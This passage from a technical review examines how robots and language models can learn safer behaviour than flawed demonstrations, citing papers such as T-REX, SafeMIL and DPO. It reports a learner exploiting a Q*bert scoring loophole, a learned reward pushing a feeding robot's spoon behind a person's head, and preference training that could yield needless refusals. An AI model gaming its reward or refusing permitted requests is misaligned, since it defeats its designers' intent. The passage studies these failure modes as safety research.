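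Finally, the cost labels may be wrong. If a sensor never detects collisions from behind, reversing into things will be labelled harmless, and more data from the same sensor will only make the learner more confident that it is. Again, the learner cannot tell this world from one in which reversing is safe, but independent inspection of some of the recorded runs could distinguish them.

Random labelling errors are less harmful when the learner only compares actions. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, safe actions are labelled hazardous 10% of the time and hazardous actions 90% of the time, so the learner can still rank them correctly. But the errors can make safe policies appear to exceed a safety budget. A policy that is safe on all 1,000 steps would have about 100 steps labelled hazardous, so no policy would meet a budget of 25. An engineer who knows the error rate can estimate the true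 fraction of hazardous steps by subtracting 0.1 from the labelled fraction and dividing by 0.8.

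## Can rankings of imperfect demonstrations show the way to a safer policy?

Joining safe steps from different trajectories requires a record of how dangerous each step was, which is often unavailable. But a person who cannot score the danger of each step may still be able to watch two recordings and pick the safer one. A learner can infer from such comparisons what makes one trajectory better than another, then look for behaviour better than any in the data.

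*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward from behaviour. Its usual forms assume that demonstrators act almost optimally, so they look for a reward that justifies what the demonstrators did, including their mistakes. With rankings, a learner can instead look for a reward that explains why some trajectories were worse than others.

### From a ranking to a reward

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX. It first trains a neural network to assign a reward to each step, so that better trajectories have higher totals. If R(τ) is the total for trajectory τ, the network minimises the sum of

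−log [exp R(τⱼ) / (exp R(τᵢ) + exp R(τⱼ))]

over all pairs in which τⱼ ranks above τᵢ. The fraction is the predicted probability that τⱼ is the better of the two. If the network gives τⱼ a total 2 points higher than τᵢ, this probability is 88% and the penalty is 0.13. If the total is 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the penalty is 2.13. Chatbot developers train reward models on people's preferences in much the same way. T-REX then trains a policy by trial and error to earn as much of the learned reward as possible.

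In the two-stage robot example, A and B tie, so comparing their runs doesn't show which route is better at either stage. Suppose the data also include a run that took the hazardous route at both stages. A's run ranks above it and differs from it only at S, so the safe route at S must have a higher reward than the hazardous one. B's run also ranks above it and differs from it only at M, so the same is true at M. A policy that maximises this reward takes the safe route at both stages and has a cost of 0.

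The team tested T-REX on eight Atari video games. A partly trained program supplied 12 demonstrations of each game, which the researchers ranked by score, but they hid the scores from the learner. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, it averaged 221 points, while the best demonstration scored 32. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. These averages come from the best of three training runs.

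T-REX tolerated some errors in the rankings. On a simulated hopping robot, it coped with up to about 15% of pairs being in the wrong order after the team swapped neighbours in the ranking. Online workers who ranked the Atari demonstrations from video ordered only 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. But swapping neighbours mostly confuses runs of similar quality. If rankers consistently prefer fast runs and overlook the near-collisions in them, the learned reward may favour near-collisions too.

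Training by trial and error can also be dangerous outside a simulator. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, avoid this by labeling a fixed dataset with the learned reward, then training a policy that stays close to the recorded actions. On simulated robots, the policy performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. However, they tuned the share of trajectories to rank separately for each task, and they didn't measure safety.

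### Rankings made from noise

D-REX, which Brown and colleagues published later in 2019, needs no human rankings:

1. Clone the demonstrators.
2. Let the clone act, but replace each of its actions with a random one with probability η. Repeat this at several noise levels η.
3. Rank runs with less noise above runs with more.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking and train a policy on it, as in T-REX.

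This works only if random actions make behaviour worse. Brown and colleagues analyse a clone that chooses the best of n actions with probability q in every state. With noise, the share of its actions that are not the best is

(1 − q)(1 − η) + η(n − 1)/n.

This share rises with η only if q is greater than 1/n, that is, if the clone does better than chance. The clone of A and B takes the safe route half the time, no better than a random policy, so its expected cost is 1 at every noise level and the ranking is meaningless. If the demonstrators took the hazardous route 70% of the time, noise would reduce this towards 50%. D-REX would then rank the noisier, safer runs as worse and learn to reward the hazardous route.

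Noise can also make behaviour worse overall while making one part of it safer. Brown and colleagues reason that features more common in runs with little noise are probably good, but the demonstrators' bad habits are more common in those runs too. Suppose every driver follows the car in front too closely. The clone will do the same, except when random braking interrupts the habit. The noisy runs may still deserve their low rank because they contain more crashes, but the learned reward could favour following closely.

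In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) point out that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. They prove that, with three runs, its training objective places the middle run's total reward exactly halfway between the other two, whether the noise levels are 0%, 50% and 100% or 0%, 1% and 100%. Their own method estimates how quickly performance falls as noise increases. On three simulated robots, its learned rewards correlated with the true reward at 0.94 or higher. D-REX's correlations were 0.62 and about 0.85 on two of the robots, and the paper gives both 0.80 and −0.02 for the third.

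*Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) also notes that noise is effective only if it affects vital states. If a disaster requires one particular mistake at one particular moment, the noisy runs may never include it.

### How imperfect must the demonstrations be?

Brown and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees a learner will beat its demonstrations. They write the learned reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance from an obstacle, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The learner is certain to beat the demonstrations' average return if

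J* − J_D > m + 2e/(1 − γ),

where

- J* is the highest possible return and J_D is the demonstrations' average return;
- m is the occupancy mismatch, the largest difference in any feature's discounted total between the best policy and the learner;
- e is the largest error in the learned reward in any state;
- γ is the discount factor.

If γ is 0.9, e is 0.01 and m is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.02/0.1 = 0.3. The learner then falls short of the best return by at most 0.3, so it is guaranteed to beat demonstrations that fall short by more. The demonstrators in the two-stage example do, if reward is the negative of cost. The lowest possible cost is 0, and their average discounted cost is 0.95, because A's hazard comes one step later and counts as 0.9.

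The theorem compares the learner only with the demonstrations' average. The same reasoning would guarantee that the learner beats the best demonstration if that demonstration also fell short by more than 0.3, which is impossible if the data contain even one flawless run.

The condition is harder to meet for longer tasks. If γ is 0.99, the demonstrations must fall short by more than 2.1. The error e is the largest error in any state, including states that no demonstration visited, so accurate predictions of the rankings on recorded trajectories do not establish that e is small.

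### Worst scores in Atari games

Because worst-case performance matters for safety, Brown and colleagues compared the lowest scores of the demonstrator, the clone and D-REX.

| Game | Demonstrator's lowest score | Clone's lowest score | D-REX's lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 900 | 528 | 2,916 |
| Breakout | 17 | 13 | 62 |
| Enduro | 37 | 35 | 152 |
| Pong | −5 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 575 | 650 | 7,675 |
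| Seaquest | 320 | 280 | 800 |
| Space Invaders | 190 | 120 | 575 |

D-REX's lowest score was better than the demonstrator's in six of the seven games. In Pong, it lost by the largest possible margin.

Brown and colleagues describe the six policies as safer than the demonstrator, but a low game score is a poor measure of harm. Scores mainly count achievements, such as enemies shot, so a low score may mean only that the player missed opportunities. A reckless player can also score well if the game rewards recklessness. In Q*bert, D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, and the table lists this as an improvement in safety. The learner also played only 20 trials per training run, too few to reveal rare disasters.

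Brown and colleagues added runs in which the player did nothing, and ranked these runs last, to stop the learner from waiting at the start screen. This could be dangerous outside a game. A ship trained this way might keep sailing in thick fog because it had learned that stopping is the worst option. They acknowledge that doing nothing may be best in extremely risky situations, and leave such cases to future work.

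### When a hazard never varies

In an idealised setting, Brown and colleagues calculate that each randomly chosen comparison rules out half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven comparisons would rule out about 99%. But some wrong rewards can survive any number of comparisons. The ranking formula depends only on the difference between two trajectories' totals, which for a weighted sum of features is

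R(τⱼ) − R(τᵢ) = Σ wₖ(Φₖ(τⱼ) − Φₖ(τᵢ)),

where wₖ is the weight of feature k and Φₖ(τ) is its total along trajectory τ. If a feature has the same total in every trajectory, it drops out, and the rankings provide no information about its weight.

Brown and colleagues suggest that a feature equally common at every noise level probably has no effect on the true reward and can be ignored. This assumption is risky when the feature is a hazard. If every forklift in the data carried the same safe load, the rankings would contain no information about overloading, and a policy trained to move goods quickly could overload the forklift. An engineer would have to add a load limit or provide examples of overloaded forklifts.

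A feature can also vary too little to separate the right rule from a wrong one. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right, so a learner can confuse getting the coin with running to the right.

Tien, He and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated robot that feeds a person, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They trained a reward on more than 52,000 comparisons between runs, and it ranked new pairs correctly 98% of the time. But in the training runs the robot had nearly always approached from the front, where moving the spoon towards the back of the head also brings it closer to the mouth. The learned reward favoured moving the spoon backwards without limit, so the trained policy moved it towards and even behind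 the person's head. This policy succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward.

In another task, scratching an itch on a person's arm with a robot, the learned reward was 93% accurate on new pairs, but the policy trained on it succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 97% for the policy trained on the true reward. In both tasks, the learned reward rated the bad policy above the good one. Tests on new pairs did not reveal the problem because those pairs came from the same kinds of runs as the training data, while optimisation took the policy into unfamiliar states. Tien and colleagues recommend broader data and new comparisons collected during training.

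### Keeping many possible rewards

A learner can also keep many reward functions that fit the rankings and compare how a policy scores under each. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called Bayesian REX. The method describes each state with 64 learned features and samples 200,000 sets of weights, favouring those that fit the rankings well. It then calculates a policy's expected return under each set. The value that 95% of these returns exceed is a lower bound on how good the policy is, given the rankings.

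The table shows some of the results. The ordinary policy is the best of four that the team trained on the true score. The team trained the optimised policy on the most probable learned reward.

| Game | Policy | Average predicted return | Lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Ordinary | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout | Ordinary | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
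| Breakout | Doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | Optimised | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing had a high average because the game lasted much longer and many of the sampled reward functions gave a little for each step. The lower bound exposed this problem, but it was less reliable in Breakout. There it put doing nothing slightly above the weakest ordinary policy and rated the optimised policy as the riskiest, although it was the best. This was probably because no demonstration had hit the top layers of bricks, so the rankings didn't show whether hitting them was good. After the team added one ranked run of the optimised policy and one of doing nothing, the bound rose to 289 for the optimised policy and fell to −13.5 for doing nothing.

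The bound offers some protection against hazards that never varied in the data. Suppose the weight of such a feature is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. For a policy that accumulates 100 units of the feature, the 95% lower bound on that feature's contribution is −90. The protection works only if one of the learned features represents the hazard. The bound accounts for uncertainty about the reward, but it doesn't account for unusually bad runs because it applies to a policy's average over runs.

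The test closest to physical harm used Enduro, a racing game. The team recorded four styles of human play. Ramming other cars had the lowest bound, −214, compared with −113 for good driving.

### Using limits on each demonstrator's mistakes

Rankings cannot separate demonstrators who are equally imperfect but good at different things, such as A and B. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead use a declared limit εₖ on how far each demonstrator k falls short of the best possible return. They keep only the rewards that respect every limit:

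best return under r − demonstrator k's return under r ≤ εₖ, for every k.

Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the set of possible rewards can only shrink or stay the same.

Suppose a robot passes three junctions. At each, one side is safe and the other carries a penalty of 1, so there are eight possible maps. Demonstrator C goes right, left, left. D goes left, right, left, and E goes left, left, right. The engineer knows that each demonstrator made at most one mistake. Under that limit, C's route leaves four possible maps. Adding D's route leaves two, and adding E's leaves only the map in which left is always safe. The learner can now avoid every penalty by always going left, although every demonstrator made a mistake.

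A majority vote would also find this route. With only A and B at two junctions, the limits allow two maps, one where left is always safe and one where right is always safe, so the original ambiguity remains.

### What Theorem 3.7 guarantees

Kim and colleagues prove one guarantee for demonstrators who are close to optimal, individually or as a mixture. Their Theorem 3.7 drops this condition but requires the demonstrators to cover enough different behaviour to expose every seriously wrong reward.

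Let d* and dₖ be the occupancy measures of the optimal policy and demonstrator k, and let r·d be the average reward that r gives to occupancy measure d. Take any reward r̃ under which the optimal policy falls short of the best return by more than δ. The theorem requires a demonstrator k and another reward r′, under which the optimal policy really is optimal, such that

- (r̃ − r′)·(d* − dₖ) > 0, meaning that a change from r′ to r̃ helps the optimal policy more than it helps demonstrator k; and
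- demonstrator k's shortfall under r′ is between εₖ − δ and εₖ.

Demonstrator k's shortfall under r̃ is then

(optimal policy's shortfall under r̃) + (r̃ − r′)·(d* − dₖ) + (k's shortfall under r′) > δ + 0 + (εₖ − δ) = εₖ.

This breaks demonstrator k's limit, so r̃ is not in the set. Under every reward that remains, the optimal policy is therefore within δ of the best.

This does not guarantee that a policy trained on one of those rewards will be safe. A reward that is the same everywhere gives the optimal policy the highest score, but every other policy ties with it. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the remaining reward that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be bad. They also suggest penalising actions that no demonstrator took, which is a form of pessimism.

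### What if the limits are wrong?

The theory assumes that no declared limit is too low, and Theorem 3.7 also requires the limits it uses to be within δ of the true values. Both conditions matter in the three-junction example. If the engineer cautiously allows each demonstrator two mistakes instead of one, five maps remain, including the one in which right is always safe. If the engineer allows no mistakes, no map remains, so the engineer can at least tell that something is wrong.

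A less obvious failure occurs if C claims to make no mistakes while D and E each admit to making up to two. The only map that fits these claims is the one in which all of C's choices are safe. The learner then copies C's mistake at the first junction, and nothing in the data reveals the mistake.

When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data. To do this for safety, an engineer must be able to measure safety on those data, but may have needed demonstrations because they had no such measure.

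### Comparison with other methods

Kim and colleagues also construct a case where ranking fails. Each demonstrator makes a single choice among three actions, whose rewards must sum to 1. One demonstrator always takes the best action. Two middling demonstrators nearly always take the second-best, and one bad demonstrator always takes the worst. The rankings place each of the other three above the bad demonstrator. Two of these three comparisons favour the second-best action, so the ranking formula gives it all the reward.

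This objection is narrow because the data include an optimal demonstrator, but the rankings never compare it with the middling ones. Adding one such comparison would make the best action rank first.

Their experiments are a better test of learning without an optimal demonstrator. In a simulated 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, they compared their method with a standard one that tends to assign high reward to whatever demonstrators do often. The table shows how far the optimal policy fell short of the best return under the learned reward, so lower numbers are better.

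| Demonstrators | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more shortcut than the last | Kim and colleagues' | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more shortcut than the last | Standard | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different single shortcut | Kim and colleagues' | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different single shortcut | Standard | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each of the 20 demonstrators knew a different shortcut, 19 of them ignored any given one, so a majority vote would have ignored every shortcut. Kim and colleagues' method still learned a reward under which using all the shortcuts was close to optimal.

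They also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that require up to five tools, such as addition and division. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool. With all five demonstrators in the data, the model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool 75% of the time, up from 64% with one demonstrator. The standard method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

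Both experiments set every limit to 0.1, even when some demonstrators were much better than others. This suggests rough limits can work, but the team did not test how wrong they can be. The experiments measured skill, not safety, and neither trained a policy on the learned reward, the step where the feeding robot went wrong.

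## What can be learned from examples of unsafe behaviour?

Ranking trajectories takes effort, but unsafe examples often accumulate on their own. Police keep reports of crashes, and chatbot users flag toxic replies. The rest of the data is usually unlabelled, and some of it may be just as unsafe. A learner can look for steps that are more common in the known unsafe trajectories than in the unlabelled ones, then copy the unlabelled ones while avoiding those steps.

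### Finding the costly steps

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) trains a network to estimate a cost between 0 and 1 for each step. The data are a small set of unsafe trajectories and a larger unlabelled mixture, and neither includes rewards or costs. Training pushes the estimated total costs of the unsafe trajectories above those of the mixture, using the same formula that T-REX applies to ranked pairs.

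Comparing single trajectories would often mislead the network, because a trajectory from the mixture may be unsafe too. SafeMIL therefore compares the average totals of two groups, each with K trajectories. If a share p of the mixture is safe, a group drawn from it contains at least one safe trajectory with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

When 10% of the mixture is safe, the chance that a group drawn from it contains at least one safe trajectory is 10% for a group of one, 57% for a group of eight and almost 100% for a group of 128, the size used in the main experiments. Burnwal and colleagues prove that if all unsafe trajectories have about the same cost, the unsafe group has a higher total cost than the mixed group with this probability. If the costs vary, one safe trajectory may not be enough to make the mixed group's total lower, but large groups still help because their averages vary less.

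SafeMIL then clones the mixture, giving each trajectory a weight of exp(−estimated total cost/0.5). A trajectory with an estimated total cost of 1 counts about 55 times as much as one with a cost of 3.

In the two-stage robot example, suppose the mixture contains demonstrators A and B, and the one run marked unsafe took the hazardous route at both stages. Each hazardous step is more common in the unsafe run than in the mixture, so the network learns to assign both steps a high cost. But A and B each took one hazardous route, so they get equal weights and the clone's expected cost is still 1. A variant of SafeMIL that weights each step by one minus its estimated cost would copy only the safe steps, for a total cost of 0. Labelling a single run as unsafe can therefore be enough to make a learner safer than both A and B.

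### Recovering safe runs from a mixture

The experiments did not test this possibility, because the mixtures contained complete safe runs. Burnwal and colleagues took high-reward runs from a public benchmark, labelled the quarter with the highest costs unsafe and the quarter with the lowest costs safe, and left out the rest. The learner received 50 unsafe runs and an unlabelled mixture of 200 safe and unsafe runs. Depending on the task, the average cost was 10 to 16 for safe runs and 88 to 325 for unsafe runs.

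The table shows how much higher each policy's average cost was than that of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs. The four baselines include the plain clone.

| Task | Clone of the mixture | Best baseline | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Point robot, circle | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
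| Point robot, goal | 10.3 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Point robot, buttons | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL had the lowest cost on four of the six tasks without becoming inactive. Its return was at least 0.87 on every task, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the reference policy scores 1. On the circle task, it did clearly worse than a simpler method that ranks every trajectory in the mixture above every unsafe one. On the buttons task, SafeMIL's cost was lower than the reference policy's on average, but 97 higher in the worst fifth of its runs.

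Real data rarely divide so neatly into safe and unsafe runs. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, therefore kept all the benchmark's high-reward runs in the mixture, whatever their cost. OSIL also learns a cost for each step, but then uses dynamic programming to estimate Q(s, a), the total cost that follows an action. It trains the policy to minimise

average of −log π(a|s) + α × (estimated total cost from the start).

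The weight α rises when the policy's estimated safety cost is higher than that of the recorded actions and falls when it is lower. OSIL can therefore avoid actions that are harmless in themselves but lead to danger. On the same six tasks, it outperformed the best baseline on safety by a factor of nearly 2.8. In principle, its backward calculation could also join safe parts of unsafe trajectories, but these mixtures again included low-cost runs that it could copy.

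### What the unsafe examples must contain

On the circle task, OSIL became less safe as the number of unsafe examples fell from 50 to 5, and as the share of wrong labels among them rose from zero to 50%. It still did better than the other methods when 20% of the labels were wrong.

The label "unsafe" also has to mean only that a run was dangerous. When Burnwal and colleagues filled the unsafe set with both dangerous runs and runs that had merely earned little reward, none of the methods learned a safe policy on the two tasks tested. A run can earn little reward in many ways, such as by standing still or going the wrong way, so these runs left too few examples of danger in the set.

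As with rewards learned from rankings, a learned cost can penalise the wrong feature, such as darkness if most of the reported crashes happened at night. It can also miss a hazard that is equally common in both sets of data. Burnwal and colleagues warn that a learner may not avoid an important kind of unsafe behaviour if its examples don't include it.

### When the data stop short of danger

Some datasets have the opposite problem of containing almost no unsafe steps. People who collect robot data often stop a run just before a collision. The last recorded state is safe, but the robot may already be moving too fast to stop. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call a state a *dead end* if no policy can avoid failure from there.

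For a braking car, the boundary is easy to calculate. A car travelling at speed v with maximum deceleration b needs v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 metres per second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres. A car 24 metres from a wall at that speed has not crashed yet, but it cannot stop in time. At half the speed, it would need only 6.25 metres.

A learner can find dead ends by dynamic programming if it tracks the worst state ahead instead of the total cost. Let h(s) be positive if state s is unsafe, and zero or negative otherwise. The calculation is

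Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ × max{h(s), V(s′)},

where V(s′) is the lowest Q available from the next state. A positive V marks a state from which even the best policy ends in danger. If the data contain no unsafe states, h is never positive, so V isn't either, and every dead end looks safe. Removing harmful text from a language model's training data could leave a similar gap.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, fill the gap with a written description of the constraint. Their method, PROCO, works in four steps:

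1. A language model reads the description and writes a cost function. Its instructions are to be stricter than the constraint, so that states close to danger also count as unsafe.
2. The program checks the function on up to 100 known unsafe samples, all of which it should flag, and on the safe data, where it should flag neither too many states nor too few. If the function fails, the language model tries again.
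3. A dynamics model, trained on the recorded data, simulates short runs from recorded states with some random noise in the actions. PROCO keeps the runs that reach a state the function marks as unsafe.
4. The learner uses these runs to find dead ends, then trains a policy with an existing method for fixed data.

The strict cost function matters because errors build up over a simulated run. If it counts a warning zone around each obstacle as unsafe, a simulation starting from a dead end reaches an unsafe state in fewer steps, so less error builds up first.

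Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks after deleting the unsafe steps from the data, though much of what led up to those steps remained. They added PROCO to three existing methods, FISOR, CAPS and LSPC. In the table, the cost limit is 1, and rewards are scaled so that 0 is the lowest return in the data and 1 is the highest.

| Method | Average cost | Tasks within the limit | Average reward |
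|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 4.44 | 0 | 0.36 |
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0 | 0.50 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.60 | 15 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 1 | 0.38 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.69 | 12 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 6.99 | 2 | 0.38 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 1.44 | 8 | 0.19 |

The clone exceeded the limit on every task, although its training data contained no unsafe steps. PROCO made all three methods much safer but reduced their reward by at least half. With FISOR, the reward was below 0.1 on nine of the 17 tasks, close to that of the worst run in the data, so some of the added safety probably came from the agent doing very little.

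PROCO's safety fell when Xue and colleagues removed the dynamics model, the instruction to be strict, or the checks on the cost function. The checks use real unsafe samples, so PROCO still needs some unsafe examples. A hazard missing from the written description will also be missing from the cost function unless the samples reveal it.

### Inferring limits from safe demonstrators

If all the demonstrators are known to be safe, a learner can infer something about the limits they respect without seeing any unsafe behaviour. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this when demonstrators have different goals, such as drivers turning left and right at the same junction. Its method, CoCoRL, describes each policy by its expected total for each feature in a list. It assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these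 features, but the weights and the limits on the costs are unknown.

Suppose one safe driver speeds for 2 seconds per trip and tailgates for 8, while another speeds for 8 and tailgates for 2. A policy that does each for 5 seconds is exactly halfway between them. Its cost is therefore halfway between theirs, whatever the weights, and if both drivers are within a limit, so is the policy. In general, if policy π has feature totals f(π) = Σ λᵢ f(πᵢ), with weights λᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1, then

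cost(π) = Σ λᵢ cost(πᵢ) ≤ limit.

CoCoRL treats every such blend of the demonstrators as safe and searches the blends for the one that best achieves a new goal. It rejects a policy with 1 second of speeding and 1 second of tailgating, because it doesn't assume that less of a feature is safer. Keeping less distance from other cars, for example, would be more dangerous. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies could be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

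Like a perfect clone, such a blend can't improve on the safest demonstrator on any single cost, but it can balance several. If the limits were 6 seconds each, each driver would break one and the halfway policy would break neither, although the guarantee wouldn't cover this case.

One unsafe demonstrator is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose the limit on speeding is 10 seconds and a third driver speeds for 20. Policies that speed for 14 seconds may now count as safe, and if speeding helps with the new goal, the learner will favour them. Adding more careful drivers doesn't help, because a new demonstration can enlarge the set of blends but never shrink it. A majority vote could overrule the reckless driver, but CoCoRL has to assume that every demonstrator is safe. Lindner and colleagues name this assumption as one of the method's main limitations.

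In a driving simulation, every policy that CoCoRL found within the set it inferred from demonstrations was safe, even when it learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. It needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high returns. When it found no policy within the set, it fell back on stopping the car before the junction. Methods that inferred a reward usually avoided crashes, but they broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. These methods treated the limits as penalties, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

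### Safe demonstrators, unsafe learners

Perfectly safe demonstrators don't guarantee a safe learner. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) recorded people steering simulated robots by keyboard through four tasks without incurring any safety cost. Their method, SafeQIL, learns by trial and error in the simulator, where it receives rewards but no information about costs. It treats unfamiliar states as potentially dangerous. A classifier estimates whether each state could have come from the demonstrations, and unfamiliar states earn a penalty instead of the task reward. SafeQIL also limits the value it assigns to an unfamiliar state relative to a demonstrated one.

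| Task | People | SafeQIL | Trial and error with no safety method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 0 | 34 | 49 |
| Point robot, circle | 0 | 29 | 392 |
| Car, buttons | 0 | 70 | 299 |
| Car, pushing | 0 | 57 | 245 |

SafeQIL was much safer than ordinary trial and error on three tasks and somewhat safer on the fourth, but it was far less safe than the people it learned from.

These results came from 40 demonstrations per task. On two of the tasks, Papadopoulos and Vouros also tried two, four and eight times as many, and nearly every method generally did worse. They suggest that the demonstrators' strategies drifted, since the extra demonstrations came from later sessions. If a person steers left around an obstacle one day and right the next, a learner that blends the two may drive straight at it. Papadopoulos and Vouros did not test this explanation, for example by collecting the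 same number of demonstrations with one fixed strategy. One method, which rewards a learner for being hard to distinguish from the demonstrators, partly recovered with eight times the data, so the harm from inconsistency may lessen with enough demonstrations.

### Matching or beating demonstrations on every cost

CoCoRL can't go beyond its demonstrators because it doesn't know which direction is safer. An engineer often does know, and can list quantities that should be as low as possible. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, train a learner to match or beat the demonstrations on every listed cost at once. They measure how far it falls short by its *subdominance*. If fₖ(τ) is the total of cost k along the learner's trajectory τ, and fₖ(τ′) is the total along a demonstration τ′, the subdominance is

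Σₖ max{0, αₖ(fₖ(τ) − fₖ(τ′)) + 1}.

A cost adds to the sum unless the learner beats the demonstration on it by at least 1/αₖ. A large improvement on one cost can't make up for a shortfall on another, because no term can be negative.

If the subdominance is zero, the learner's trajectory has a lower total than the demonstration on every listed cost. The trajectory is then at least as good under any weighting of those costs, so the engineer doesn't have to decide how many near misses are as bad as one collision.

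For the two-stage robot, we can take the hazards at S and at M as the listed costs and set both values of αₖ to 1. The subdominance, averaged over A's and B's demonstrations, is then 3 for a run that takes both hazardous routes, 2 for a copy of A or B, and 1 for a run that takes both safe routes. It can't reach zero, because no run can beat a cost of 0 by a margin. Minimising it still leads the learner to the safe route at both stages, because A demonstrates the safe route at S and B demonstrates it at M.

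Reckless demonstrators do little harm, because a demonstration stops affecting training once the learner beats it by the margin on every cost. The learner still needs a way to discover better behaviour. The main version of the method learns by trial and error, while another reweights the recorded trajectories.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft. When trained on demonstrations from people using a game controller, the main version of the method averaged a score of 193, compared with 173 for the people. All five competing methods had negative averages. These scores measure task performance, not safety alone.

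The guarantee does not cover costs that are missing from the list. In the same experiments, T-REX learned to keep a pole upright on a moving cart almost perfectly, but it moved the cart sideways much more than the demonstrators did, because its learned reward put little weight on that movement. A learner that minimises subdominance could likewise neglect an unlisted cost. For example, if a ship's listed costs are its speed in harbour and the time it spends near other ships, it could lower both by moving slowly through empty shallows, and run aground. Adding shallow water to the list would remove that incentive, but someone would have to anticipate the problem before the ship sails.

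## When does preference training make a language model safer than its training responses?

Nobody can list every harmful thing a language model might write, so developers often rely on *preference data*, which are judgements that one response is better than another. As with ranked trajectories, a model trained on these comparisons may learn what made one response better and improve on both in the same way, even if both are flawed.

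A widely used method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). It starts from a *reference model*, usually one that has already learned to follow instructions by copying example answers. Given a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, training minimises

−log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]),

where π₀ is the reference model, π is the model in training and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). T-REX applies the same formula to ranked trajectories, but in DPO the reward for a response is β times the logarithm of how much the model has raised its probability. A lower β lets the model move further from the reference model.

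### A direction from two flawed responses

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) first tested the idea on a trivial feature, the number of bold headings in a response. Their model wrote 5.9 on average. After training to copy responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference cut the number to 1.1. The pairs taught the model whether to write more or fewer headings, but not how many. Pairs that favour slightly more cautious answers could similarly produce a model that refuses harmless requests.

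The team then applied the method to general skills. They trained an early version of Tülu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, to prefer the responses of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, without checking which response was better. Across 11 tests, the larger Qwen model averaged 57.5 and the smaller 45.8, while the Tülu model rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's own preference data, which relied on much stronger models, raised its average to 63.0.

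Geng and colleagues prove a version of this result for logistic regression, a simple classifier that weighs up the features of its input. A student learns to prefer one teacher's answers over those of a worse teacher. Let α measure how closely a model's weights match the correct ones, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. The student improves if

(α_better − α_worse)(1 − α_student²) > α_student × overlap,

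where the overlap is how strongly the difference between the teachers' errors reinforces the student's own errors. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the left side is 0.096, so the overlap must be below about 0.12. In a model with over 2,000 weights, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs meet this condition, because their errors have little to do with the student's. But if the better teacher's errors pointed the same way as the student's and the worse teacher's were unrelated, the overlap would be 0.48, and training would initially make the student worse. This is a real concern for language models, whose mistakes are correlated.

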